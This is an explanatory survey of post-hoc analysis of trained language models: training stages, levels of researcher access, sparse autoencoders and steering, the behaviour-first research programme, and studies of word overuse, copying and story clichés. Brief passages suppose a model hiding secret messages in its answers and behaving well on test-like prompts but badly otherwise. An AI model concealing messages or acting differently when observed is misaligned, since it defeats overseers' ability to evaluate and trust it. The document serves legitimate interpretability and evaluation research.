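# Analysing generative models after training: behaviours, differences and mechanisms

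## What it means to study a finished model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media after training on a large collection of examples. Its builders choose the training procedure, but they do not write down what the model learns from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, takes this as its starting point. Even the developer has to find out by experiment what the trained model does. Post-hoc analysis is the study of a trained model to find out what it does, how it differs from other models, and what inside it produces its behaviour.

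### How developers make a generative model

Studies of finished models usually examine language models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It generates text by repeatedly scoring every token that could come next, given the text so far, and adding one of them. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. In post-training, developers train the model further until it follows instructions and answers in a way that people like.

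Post-training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference learning uses pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one and rejected the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, first trains a separate reward model to predict the judges' choices, then uses the reward model's scores to reward the language model's own answers. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers can reward correct ones without using judges.

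Pretraining takes far more computation than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and then a short stage with long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days. The gap was wider still for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. According to Türkoğlu, its post-training used about 65 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total computation), against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3, the model it was built on. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Post-training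 can change visible behaviour a great deal with relatively little computation, which makes the models before and after it a natural pair to compare.

### What is left when training stops

What remains is a file of numbers, the weights (for practical purposes another word for the parameters), and the code that runs them. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations do not: these are the intermediate numbers that the model computes afresh, layer by layer, for each input. In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, every token has a running list of such numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. From the final state of the list the model computes the logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax formula turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities,

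$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

and a draw from these probabilities gives the next token of the output. Training also leaves traces outside the model, namely the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers saved along the way.

A finished model is a generative model whose weights do not change while someone studies it. Even a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining qualifies. A commercial chatbot sometimes doesn't, because it combines a model with instructions, filters and perhaps a search tool, and the company can replace the model without changing the chatbot's name. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) complained that hosted models change from day to day and that companies often retire them. Barez and colleagues observe that if the weights keep changing after an evaluation,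 the evaluation describes an earlier snapshot of the model.

The terms "base model" and "fine-tuned model" are relative to a given round of further training. The base model is the model before that round, and the fine-tuned model is the model after it. The pretrained model is the base model for the assistant, and the assistant may in turn be the base model for a company's customer-service bot.

The phrase "post-training analysis" can mean either analysis done after training or analysis of the post-training stage. Some studies are both. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines post-training using only finished models. It compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their final post-trained versions. For three of the six, the developers had also released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could follow the change step by step. It is clearer to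 keep "post-training" for the stage and to call the study of finished models "post-hoc analysis".

### Three questions about one overused word

In post-hoc analysis, researchers take the trained model as given. Researchers who study training instead ask which data and which procedure give a good model, and they can answer most directly by training several models that differ in one respect. Holtzman and colleagues write that researchers who cannot easily train a model can still predict what it will and won't do, even if they cannot say what a differently trained model would have done.

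An older division, from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), separates what a model does from why it does it (causes in the data) and how it does it (internal mechanisms). In the paper's example, GPT-3 usually adds small numbers correctly after seeing a few sums. One can observe this behaviour, look for the parts of the prompt or training data that influenced it, or look for the procedure inside the model and ask whether it amounts to addition or merely correlates with it. Current post-hoc analysis includes all three and puts more emphasis on comparing models.

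A chatbot that overuses a word illustrates each question. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and cut each in half. They then had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue from the first half. Base is the pretrained model, and Instruct is the version after post-training.

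To ask what a model does is to ask about its behaviours. In this field, a behaviour is a regularity in a model's outputs that one can predict from its inputs. For example, Instruct wrote the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, which supports a modest prediction that, given half a medical abstract, it will use the verb about once in 8,000 words.

*How does it differ from that one?* Base wrote "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and Instruct's rate was about 29 times as high. "Nuanced" rose more steeply, from 0.6 to 51.4, but that ratio is less reliable because 0.6 per million in a corpus of 2.3 million words is only about one occurrence. "Radar" also rose, from 0.6 to 16.4, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on the subject where Base did not. Any such difference is measured on a particular set of prompts. Still, the general pattern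 holds up well, since of 32 words that earlier researchers had listed as typical of chatbots, Instruct used 28 more often than Base did.

Juzek and Ward worked only with text. To find what inside the model is responsible for its use of "underscore", a researcher would take places where "underscore" and "show" both fit and look for a pattern in the activations that raises the logit of "underscore". The researcher would then weaken that pattern and check whether the word becomes rarer while the rest of the prose stays intact.

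The training question is which step produced the habit. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, listed several possible causes, including the choice of algorithm, the model's associations with scientific writing, and human feedback, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In 2025 the researchers imitated the feedback step. Participants from countries of the Global South, where technology companies often recruit their raters, chose between two abstracts of equal length, one of which contained more of the suspect words. They chose that version in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings.

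That preference is small, though statistically significant. In pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise, that version was preferred only 46.6 per cent of the time. Base and Instruct also differ in ways other than preference learning, and the companies don't disclose the details of their feedback procedures. Human feedback is therefore only a plausible cause of the habit, but the word counts hold whatever the cause.

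### Levels of access

How many of these questions a researcher can take up depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What it makes possible | Questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending prompts and reading the output | What the model does; how its output differs from another model's |
| Logits | Reading the score of every candidate token, including those that never appear | The same, with less sampling noise |
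| Weights | Reading and changing activations; training the model further | What inside the model is responsible |
| Training data | Searching for examples that could explain an output | Where a behaviour may have come from |
| Checkpoints | Repeating any of these tests on earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared |

Text, logits and weights provide increasing levels of access to a model. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can produce text, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. It compares text-only access to crash-testing a car, and access to weights to inspecting every component as well. Auditors call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adopted from software testing. Training data and documentation fall outside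 these levels, so the same paper calls access to them "outside-the-box" access.

Text alone can be enough to tell finished models apart. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared how often twelve models from five providers used em dashes. Llama produced none, while GPT-4.1 still produced 6.97 per 1,000 words in long texts after an explicit instruction to avoid them. The paper treats the rate as a signature of how developers fine-tuned each model, but showing that fine-tuning caused the differences requires evidence beyond the counts.

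Sampled text is weak evidence that a model lacks a behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so a behaviour that nobody has triggered may still exist. Logits, the model's scores for each possible next token, help a little. If a model gives a token a probability of one in 10,000, one reading of the logits reveals it, while estimating it from samples would take tens of thousands of draws. Evaluators still have to find the right prompt. Developers also have a reason to limit access to logits, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

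Many developers release only a model's final weights, which makes it "open-weight". A "fully open" release like Olmo 3 adds the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used such material to follow bias through the pretraining, midtraining and post-training of OLMo 2, an earlier family from the same institute. These records were still incomplete. For the two larger models, the developers had merged several midtraining runs, so the researchers used one run to represent them all. For the smallest, the published model did not match the last checkpoint of the run it supposedly came from.

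### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Even with access to a model's weights, researchers find its activations hard to interpret, because a single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, which are fixed combinations of the numbers. A direction that seems to stand for one concept is called a feature. For Barez and colleagues, who also allow features to have more complicated shapes, a feature's strength must predict the presence of the concept, and changing the feature must change the model's behaviour to match. A common explanation for why single numbers respond to several concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap.

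For example, suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers and it has three features: medical subject matter, $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$; formal tone, $\phi_2 = (0, 1)$; and emphasis, $\phi_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Partway through an abstract, the activation is $h = (5, 4)$. This equals both $5\phi_1 + 4\phi_2$ (medical and formal) and $2\phi_1 + 5\phi_3$ (somewhat medical and very emphatic). Projecting $h$ onto each direction doesn't settle which features are present. The projection is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 4 = 6.2$ for emphasis and 4 for formal tone, but because the directions overlap, each number can include contributions from other features.

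A sparse autoencoder is a small network that resolves such cases by favouring short descriptions. Its encoder turns $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, one for each feature in a large dictionary. Its decoder multiplies the features by their coefficients and adds them up to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both parts, over a great many activations, to make this quantity small:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

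The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the toy case, both answers reconstruct $h$ perfectly, but the medical-and-formal answer has a penalty of $9\lambda$ and the one using emphasis has a penalty of $7\lambda$, the lowest of any exact answer without negative coefficients. The autoencoder would therefore return the answer using emphasis, but with coefficients slightly below 2 and 5, because the penalty pushes all coefficients down. Later designs reduce this fault.

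Real autoencoders have to learn both the directions and the coefficients without labels. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts on which it is most active. For a model's middle layers, the dictionary commonly has four to eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to see how the output changes. Suppose the toy model has a vocabulary of two words, and computes the logit of "underscore" as $0.2h_1 + 0.5h_2$ and that of "show" as $0.4h_1$. At $(5, 4)$ the logits are 3.0 and 2.0, and softmax gives "underscore" a probability of 73 per cent. Subtracting the emphasis, $5\phi_3$, changes the activation to $(2, 0)$ and the logits to 0.4 and 0.8, which lowers the probability to 40 per cent. In a real model, a drop like that would be evidence that the emphasis direction contributes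 to the overuse of the word, though other things might contribute too. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests, but this does not mean that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal.

### The kinds of evidence

The study of finished models starts from a theoretical argument that researchers should describe a model's behaviour before trying to explain it. They can describe it from large samples of output, and they investigate live systems and single incidents to find cases that nobody thought to sample. Model diffing compares two models, either by subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version or by using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for both. To test for causes, researchers intervene inside a single model, for example by steering it.

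Researchers test these methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. They ask people or an investigator agent to find that property. An investigator agent is a language model given tools and told to find out what is unusual about another model. Researchers can also study a model using evidence from its training, including checkpoints and data attribution, which estimates which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Some researchers think the study of models should begin with this evidence.

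## The theoretical case for describing behaviour first

In 2023 Holtzman and colleagues asked readers to imagine that an industry lab releases a new kind of language model tomorrow, called the "Newformer". It outperforms every pretrained transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks (standard scored sets of tasks), and independent labs confirm the results. Its architecture is completely different. It has no attention, which transformers use to draw on other tokens in the text, and some of its components are not differentiable, so gradient-based methods fail on them. The composition of the training data is public, but no lab, including the one that made the model, can afford to repeat the training. Scaled-down versions neither perform as well nor show the same interesting behaviours.

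These conditions rule out most ways of explaining the model. Researchers can't retrain it with one thing changed, and they can't learn about it from a smaller version. They can examine the weights, but they developed their tools for transformers. They can always prompt the model and read the output. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that research should begin there, by establishing what a model does, and then ask how and why. They published the argument again, almost unchanged, in the *Journal of Social Computing* in June 2025.

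A milder version of the story has already happened. Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Researchers studied them by plotting the gates that control what the memory keeps. Transformers have no such gates, so the method could not be applied to them. Holtzman and colleagues point out that there is still no theory explaining how recurrent models such as ELMo worked, though other models replaced them long ago. They expected methods that read a transformer's attention to become obsolete in the same way.

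Questions about output carry over more easily to a new model, such as whether it repeats phrases more often than its training data does, or whether it tends to copy the input word for word when asked for a paraphrase. Copying is the paper's running example because researchers studied it in the order the paper recommends. They first noticed that transformers reproduce spans of their input, then looked inside for the parts responsible and found induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern. The paper cites work on the internal vectors that represent words as an example of the opposite order. In large models these vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. Several groups took this for a defect and tried to correct it, although nobody had linked it to a problem in the output. Later studies suggested that it may do no harm and may even help.

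### What benchmarks miss

Holtzman and colleagues argue that a benchmark measures how well a model does a task but does not describe what the model is doing, much as performance data about a bicycle would not reveal its gears. To summarise an article, for instance, a model has to copy names it has never seen before, but a summarisation score does not show whether it copies. Scores can also reward errors. Some image-captioning systems mentioned objects that were not in the picture, and standard metrics scored these captions higher because their phrasing was closer to that of the reference captions.

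Benchmarks also test only for behaviours that somebody thought of beforehand. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, will often summarise an article if "TL;DR" follows it. People found this by playing with the model's output. No set of scores would have led them to it, since a surprising gap between two scores shows, at most, where to look.

Once a behaviour has a name, researchers can use it to create new tests. Suppose somebody notices that a model can hide a secret message in its answer. A single benchmark for hidden messages would be of limited use, because researchers need to know whether the model can do this while writing poetry, code or anything else that people already test. The paper therefore calls behaviours building blocks for evaluation and reserves benchmarks for comparing results between labs.

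### A formal definition of behaviour

The paper treats a generative model as a function from an input and a source of randomness to an output, and a behaviour as a function of the input alone:

$$\mathcal{M}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{R} \to \mathcal{Y}, \qquad \mathcal{B}: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{F}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of "features", in the sense of properties that an output may have, not of directions in activation space. For an image generator, $\mathcal{B}$ might take a prompt and return the probability that the picture will contain a dog. For a language model, it might predict whether the text will get stuck in a loop. A behaviour is thus a rule for predicting the model, and its explanatory value is the mutual information between the rule's prediction and the model's output:

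$$I(\mathcal{M}(X,R);\,\mathcal{B}(X)) = H(\mathcal{M}(X,R)) - H(\mathcal{M}(X,R) \mid \mathcal{B}(X))$$

The entropy $H$ is the average number of bits needed to record the output with the best possible code. The formula takes the number of bits needed without the prediction and subtracts the number still needed with it.

Take a model that receives two types of prompt equally often. Type A asks for a quotation and type B for a paraphrase. The model copies its input with probability 0.9 on the first type and 0.1 on the second, and the only thing of interest is whether it copies. Someone who doesn't know the type can expect copying half the time, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. For someone who knows the type, the uncertainty is

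$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the rule "it copies when asked for a quotation" is worth 0.53 bits per prompt.

That value depends on the prompts as well as on the model. If nine prompts in ten asked for a quotation, the model would copy 82 per cent of the time, the uncertainty without the rule would be 0.68 bits, and the same rule would reduce it by only 0.21 bits. Holtzman and colleagues also consider giving every possible input equal weight, which they call the mechanistic distribution. Most possible inputs are gibberish, so a rule that did well under this distribution would come close to a full reverse engineering of the model.

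The remaining 0.47 bits of uncertainty could have two sources. The model may copy nine times out of ten on each quotation prompt, in which case the uncertainty is due to chance and no rule about prompts can remove it. Or it may always copy on nine-tenths of the quotation prompts and never on the others, in which case a finer rule would predict its behaviour perfectly. Running each prompt many times would show which is true.

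Finer rules take longer to state, however, and the paper wants rules that are short as well as predictive. It borrows from the principle of minimum description length, a formal version of Occam's razor, and looks for the behaviour that minimises

$$|\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{B})| + \alpha\, H(\mathcal{M}(X,R) \mid \mathcal{B}(X)).$$

The first term is the length of the rule in bits under some encoding $\mathcal{C}$. The second is the uncertainty that the rule leaves, weighted by $\alpha$, which should be larger when there are many outputs to predict. Suppose the quotation rule takes 20 more bits to write down than a rule that ignores the prompt, but leaves 0.53 bits less uncertainty per output. If $\alpha$ is the number of outputs, the quotation rule has the lower total when there are at least 38 outputs.

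The length term also penalises using a model as a description of itself. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring token uses no randomness, so its input fully determines its output, and the rule with the highest mutual information is the model itself. This rule, which Holtzman and colleagues call degenerate, predicts the output perfectly but explains nothing. Its length penalty is large, because writing out a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits. However, the rule still scores highest if $\alpha$ is large enough, and an encoding with a short name for the model would make the penalty negligible. The paper does not specify an encoding. It adds that a good behaviour should point to regularities that suggest new hypotheses, but the formula does not include this condition.

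The formula also doesn't distinguish important bits from trivial ones. The wording of a long answer may carry hundreds of bits, while whether the answer contains instructions for making a poison carries at most one. If the measure were applied to whole outputs, a good rule about phrasing would score higher than a good rule about danger. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the property first, as in the copying example, but the mathematics doesn't help them choose. The paper doesn't compute the objective for any real model, and the formalism is best read as a statement of what a good description would be.

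Holtzman and colleagues call a model that predicts another model's behaviour a metamodel. While an ordinary model generalises from its training data to new data, a metamodel has to generalise from some of the studied model's outputs to others. A description of behaviour can therefore be tested on new prompts, and it fails if it fits only the prompts that inspired it.

### From training data to output

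For language models, the paper treats describing behaviour as a question about data, namely how to characterise the text that a model generates. It then sorts behaviours by how they relate to the training data. A *shared* behaviour appears in both the training data and the model's output, such as the internet habit of writing "TL;DR" before a summary. An *idiosyncratic* behaviour appears in the output without any apparent direct cause in the training data, such as the tendency of many large translation models to give an empty translation the highest probability. An *unexpressed* behaviour is a pattern in the training data that the model fails to reproduce. The paper's example in 2023 was consistency over a very long story.

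*Contingent* behaviour, where one pattern in the data produces a different pattern in the output, is the hardest kind to find. The suggested example is the "hidden vocabulary" of the image generator DALL·E 2, nonsense words that seemed to produce particular kinds of picture. Whether this vocabulary exists is disputed and hard to settle, because showing that one nonsense word lacks its supposed meaning doesn't refute the claim that the model has some such vocabulary.

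Sorting behaviours this way requires the training data and a decision about which data count. Llama's overuse of "underscore", which Juzek and Ward measured, looks idiosyncratic compared with ordinary web text. But if human raters rewarded the word during post-training, the pattern was already in their preferences, and the habit is shared or contingent. The labels are therefore hypotheses about causes, and output alone can't confirm them.

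### Complex systems that are easy to experiment on

The paper adopts a definition of a complex system as one with many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is more than the sum of what the parts do. Behaviour of the whole is "emergent" if it is hard to predict from the parts. For example, physicists know a great deal about a single water molecule but would struggle to derive waves from it. Similarly, anyone can calculate how a single artificial neuron in a language model will respond to a given input, but that calculation doesn't show that the whole network will copy names out of an article. Engineers had once deliberately built a copying mechanism into a recurrent network, but in transformers copying arose as a side effect of a design meant to run efficiently on parallel hardware.

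Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that access to the weights would not be enough. Even if every lab released all its models, researchers still could not explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, in part because nobody can explain how anything writes a short story.

Still, they call generative models the easiest complex systems to study. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every internal state, rerun the same moment, and damage the model and then restore it, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a brain. They also know the exact rules by which each internal state leads to the next. Much of the output is ordinary text or pictures, and people quickly notice when something in these is slightly off.

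The paper lists the absence of observer effects as an advantage of generative models, meaning that a model treats the same input the same way regardless of who sends it or why. This is true of identical inputs, but a prompt written for an experiment is seldom identical to one from ordinary use, and a model can respond to the difference. The paper warns of such giveaways, which it calls "tells". A model could behave well on test-like prompts and badly on others without contradicting the claim, and the experimenter would still reach the wrong conclusion.

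### Whether the categories survive a new architecture

Holtzman and colleagues think labels like "copying" are very unlikely to go out of date as quickly as methods for reading attention, because as long as developers train models to imitate things people understand, people will recognise patterns in the result. Their evidence at the time was that recurrent networks and transformers both copy. Two newer kinds of language model that depart from the standard design now allow better tests.

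State-space models such as Mamba compress all earlier input into a memory of fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that such a model therefore cannot reliably copy a random string containing more bits than its memory holds. A memory of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They then trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model. Among models already trained on ordinary text, Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at copying and at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt.

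Copying was a meaningful category for both designs, and it revealed a difference between them that a standard score had not. Mamba was better than Pythia at predicting the next token of ordinary text. This is similar to the Newformer example, on a smaller scale. However, Jelassi and colleagues started from the architecture rather than from behaviour. They worked out what a fixed memory could not do, then looked for that failure. When a design imposes a hard limit, reasoning from the parts upwards can be quicker.

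Diffusion language models are a harder case for a definition of copying as repeating what came before. They start from a text full of gaps and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion models and small conventional transformers that differed only in training objective and in which tokens they could see. The test sequences consisted of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again, so that only copying could help. In conventional two-layer models, the repetition multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 32 on (geometric) average. In the diffusion models, the factor was about 80 when the nearby tokens on both sides of the gap were visible, and only about 9 when the tokens just to its right were hidden. The diffusion models also copied as well from later in the text to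 earlier as in the other direction, which a left-to-right model cannot do. The definition of copying therefore has to include repeating what comes later in the text.

Another well-known behaviour, the reversal curse, may be specific to one kind of training. A language model that has learned "A is B" often fails to answer "A" when asked about B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this partly to left-to-right training, which rewards predicting B after A but never A after B. *DiffER* (2026) argues that existing explanations rest almost entirely on left-to-right models, so the failure could be an artefact of that training or a deeper limit on how models learn relations. Dependence on training would not undermine the programme of Holtzman and colleagues, because researchers can run the same test on a model trained differently and learn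 from the result.

Success on a behavioural test doesn't establish which mechanism produced it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that could reverse facts because their training covered both directions. The models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries for each fact, one for each direction. The paper found little evidence of a single entry that could be read either way, although success on the behavioural test had suggested one.

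The other half of the argument, that methods for studying internals will not transfer, has only partly held up. Barez and colleagues agree that many techniques do not apply directly to Mamba and similar models, which store information in a state that they keep overwriting. According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), research on internals is still mostly about transformers, even though dedicated tools for Mamba exist. But *Towards Universality* (2024) compared the internals of the two designs and found circuits in Mamba with a structure analogous to those in transformers. One difference is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its memory only when it reaches the next one. Catruna and Radoi switched off components of their diffusion models one at a time, a standard technique from work on transformers, and it worked well.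 But all of these models are less foreign than the Newformer, since diffusion language models are usually still transformers and Mamba is differentiable throughout.

### Whether emergence matters to the argument

The word "emergent" has attracted more criticism than any other part of this way of thinking. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that researchers use it for any ability that surprises them. A typical example is three-digit addition, where accuracy in one series of models rose from 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Some such jumps become smooth curves when researchers measure success differently, and even a genuine jump does not show that anything inside the network has reorganised.

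In complexity science, they argue, emergence requires a new, shorter description that predicts the system without the underlying details. Fluid dynamics describes water this way, using pressure and total mass instead of the position of every molecule. For a language model, the description would have to include internal variables that the network uses. Their more promising cases include OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They are hesitant even about this case because another study described what the network had learned as a large "bag of heuristics".

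Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems, which weakens the comparison with the ocean. The ocean is a knowledge-out system. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so the complexity of waves comes from the system itself. A language model is a knowledge-in system, because training adjusts each parameter separately and much of the structure comes from the data. The researchers would hardly call a behaviour emergent if training had in effect programmed it into the network.

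Holtzman and colleagues use "emergence" more loosely, for behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts, and their main argument does not depend on it. The argument requires only that retraining is too expensive, that tools for studying the internals lag behind new designs, and that outputs have regularities. All three could be true of a system with no emergence in the strict sense.

The criticism does weaken the further hope that a good catalogue of behaviours will guide researchers to mechanisms. A network's outputs may follow a simple rule because of thousands of memorised cases and shortcuts. Even an accurate description of the behaviour would then lead researchers to look for a single mechanism that doesn't exist. The reversal experiments are a small example of this problem. The paper relies heavily on copying, which is a favourable case for using behaviour to find mechanisms.

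### Machine behaviour, an earlier proposal

The idea of studying machines as biologists study animals predates 2023. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) called for a science of that name, covering everything from trading algorithms to driverless cars. They too complained that the people who build AI systems mostly test whether the systems do their intended job, and that benchmarks serve more to improve performance than to observe it. They also remarked that scientists can take machines apart more easily than living things.

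Rahwan and colleagues took their framework from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. For a machine, a behaviour's function is its use to the people and institutions around the machine, which determines whether developers copy the behaviour or drop it. Evolution includes design choices that persist because later systems reuse earlier parts. Rahwan and colleagues wanted to ask these questions about single machines, groups of machines, and groups of machines and people together. At this last scale, a small bias in one news-ranking algorithm might add up to a shift in public opinion.

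Holtzman and colleagues propose a narrower programme than Rahwan and colleagues did. It deals with the output of one model at a time and largely leaves out users and markets. But they give a criterion for a good description, which the earlier proposal lacked, and they argue that the work is urgent because models have become too expensive for most researchers to retrain. They also put description before mechanism, whereas Rahwan and colleagues treated their four questions as complementary.

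Two years later, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, turned the programme into methodological advice. They separate prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording gives the best score, from prompt science, which varies prompts to discover and confirm regularities. They claim that prompting has revealed capabilities nobody knew to look for, while work on internals has so far mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. They support this with a list of successes, such as the finding that models solve more mathematics problems when told to think step by step, but the list leaves out prompting experiments that led nowhere. They also say that the most important findings hold across families of sufficiently large models, yet they leave open which prompts will keep working when a model changes.

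An experiment by McCoy and colleagues, described by Holtzman and Tan, shows what a good behavioural rule can look like. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A language model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the ones commonly used on the internet, but did far worse with others. The rule that the model does better with common shifts is short, predicts performance on untested ciphers, and suggests where in the training data to look for the cause.

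## What large samples of output reveal

The simplest way to find a behaviour is to send a finished model the same prompt many times, count a feature of its answers and compare the count with a reference, such as human writing, the training data or another model's output. Juzek and Ward, for example, compared how often two versions of Llama used "underscore". The method requires access only to the model's text output, and it can be cheap. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models for 180 dollars.

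### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5.4-Mini from OpenAI and Olmo 7B Thinking from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model received each of five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times. The stories totalled 12.8 million words and averaged about 640 words.

The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2 per cent of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1 per cent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 per cent. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In one Gemini story, Elias has kept an obsidian lighthouse for forty years and tends a captured nebula instead of a lamp.

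To find these words, Hamilton and Mimno had another model, GPT-5.4-nano, list the first names, settings and professions in each story, and checked that every item occurred in the text. They kept 663 words that at least two of the four models had used. Then they ranked the words by how many stories each appears in and used a changepoint analysis, which looks for abrupt changes in a curve, to decide where the very common words end. This left eleven "core" words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and the location lighthouse. At least one of the eleven occurs in 88.3 per cent of the stories.

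That percentage is partly a product of the selection, since the study chose the words because they were common in these same stories. Human stories also have eleven most common words of this kind, but the study does not report what share of the stories those words would cover. Counting the models' words in human stories is more informative. "Lighthouse" appears in 235 of 272,600 human-written stories (0.09 per cent) from WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit. The comparison is not quite fair, because writers on the forum respond to a posted premise, while the models had none. But that difference would have to matter a great deal to account for a gap of nearly 600 times.

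The share of stories and the rate per million words can also rank words differently. "Elias" appears in more stories than "Mara" (26.5 per cent against 16.7), but "Mara" has more than twice the rate per million words. On average, "Mara" appears about 20 times in each story that contains it, and "Elias" about six times. The share of stories is the better measure of how often a model picks a name, because the rate per million words also depends on how often the model repeats it.

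### What the training data can explain

A model might use these words so often because they are common in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno compared the stories with 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, and with the public training data of Olmo 3. They trained a classifier to find the fiction in that data. On a balanced test set, it caught 98 per cent of the fiction, but a quarter of what it labelled fiction was something else. The table gives rates per million words for seven of the eleven words.

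| Word | Stories, all four models | Stories, Olmo only | Novels | Web fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 272 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |
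| conductor | 96 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels, and 46 times as common as in the post-training fiction. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contain any core word. The share is 3.0 per cent in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0 per cent in the DPO preference data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data, though the paper's counts by stage add up to 3,010 rather than 3,053. If Olmo used these words in proportion to their frequency in its post-training stories, about one in 25 of its own stories would contain one. These counts rule out simple frequency as the explanation, at least for Olmo, as the other three companies do not publish their data.

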